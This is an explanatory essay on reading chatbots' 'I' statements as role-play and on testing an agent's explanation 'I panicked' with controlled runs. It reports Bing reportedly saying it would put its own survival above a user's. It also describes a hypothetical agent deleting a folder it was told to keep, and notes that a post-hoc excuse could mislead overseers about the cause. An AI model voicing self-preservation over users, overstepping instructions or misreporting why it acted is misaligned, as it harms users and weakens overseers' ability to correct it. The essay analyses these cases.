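Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest a way to keep useful human terms without taking them literally. They treat a chatbot as playing a character, usually a helpful assistant. The character can believe things, want things and panic, even if the model producing the text does not. Users can predict what the character will do on that basis.

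Role-play also explains why a chatbot writes "I". Most characters who say "I" in the training text are humans with bodies to protect and things to lose, and a model that continues such text will write as they do. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over the user's. Shanahan and colleagues read this as role-play, not as evidence that the chatbot wished to survive. They warn that role-play can still do damage. For example, an agent with access to a bank account could send real money to the wrong person while playing a part.

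"Role play with large language models" uses the game of 20 questions to illustrate the gap between the character and the model. A chatbot agrees to think of an object and answers yes or no to each guess. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. The statement "I was thinking of a teapot" is then false, because the model hadn't settled on an object. The paper notes that a model could avoid this by writing the object down in hidden text. Today's reasoning models could do that in their traces, so the same statement might be true of them.

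The same method can separate different kinds of false statement. If a chatbot gives many different wrong dates when asked the same question repeatedly, it is making them up. If it keeps giving the same wrong date, it has probably learned that date, which is the nearest equivalent to an honest mistake. A chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer might also be consistent with each buyer, but it would lie to each one only about what that buyer doesn't know, such as the car's age or its mileage. Comparing its conversations with different buyers would expose the lies.

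Role-play has limits as a general account. Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models without the later training that turns them into assistants, and say it is unclear how well the idea fits models that have had it. Shevlin adds that people will struggle to treat a companion chatbot as fiction when its makers have designed it to feel real. He also notes that a character in a play is predictable because an actor or writer with a real mind decides what the character does. If no mind is behind the chatbot's character, something else has to explain why predictions about it succeed. Training on human writing could explain it, but Shevlin finds this less convincing for today's assistants, which keep a stable character and use tools to act on the world.

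### Testing "I panicked"

A user can avoid much of this dispute by asking what a phrase predicts. Suppose an agent is clearing space on a company's server and deletes a folder that it had instructions to keep. The example is invented, and so are the figures that follow. The agent might explain itself in any of these ways:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
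| "I thought the folder was empty" | The agent keeps the folder if the file list it reads shows files | It deletes the folder whatever the list shows |
| "I wanted to free up space" | The agent keeps the folder when the server has plenty of space | It deletes the folder anyway |
| "I panicked" | The agent makes more mistakes when a message says the task is urgent, and fewer when the urgency is removed | Its error rate stays the same |

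To test the third explanation, the company sets up a copy of the server where mistakes do no harm. In 200 runs, the agent receives a warning that the website will go down in ten minutes. In another 200, it receives a calm message of similar length. It deletes the protected folder in 24 of the urgent runs (12%) and 6 of the calm ones (3%). A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. By the reasoning Bürger and colleagues applied to patient records, at least three-quarters of the deletions in the urgent runs would not have happened without the urgent warning.

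The company then runs the urgent version again, but before the agent acts, a second message says that the website is safe. If deletions fall back to about 3%, withdrawing the urgency fixes the problem. If they stay near 12%, the agent doesn't behave like a person who calms down once the danger has passed, and the alarming words may have affected its later actions even though they no longer applied.

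A further test is needed because an agent told to hurry might reasonably skip some checks, which would be a trade-off rather than panic. The company could add runs in which deleting the folder frees almost no space and checking it takes no extra time. An agent that was only trading care for speed should then keep the folder. If it still deletes the folder more often when told to hurry, the urgency is causing mistakes that gain it nothing, which is closer to what people mean by panic.

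If the agent's behaviour fits all these predictions, the company has learned that the agent deletes things it shouldn't when told that something is urgent, even when deleting them doesn't help. "Panic" is a reasonable short name for that pattern. The tests don't show that the agent felt alarm. They also don't show that it knew why it had made the mistake, since anyone who saw the warning might have guessed the same cause.

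Suppose instead that the agent deletes the folder in 12% of runs with or without the warning. Urgency then probably didn't cause the mistake. In saying "I panicked", the agent still admits that it did something wrong, which a log of its actions can confirm. The rest is what a person might write after a similar mistake. The mention of panic could also lead the company to the wrong remedy. Because panic suggests a brief lapse by a normally careful worker, the company might reword its warnings and leave the agent with permission to delete the folder.
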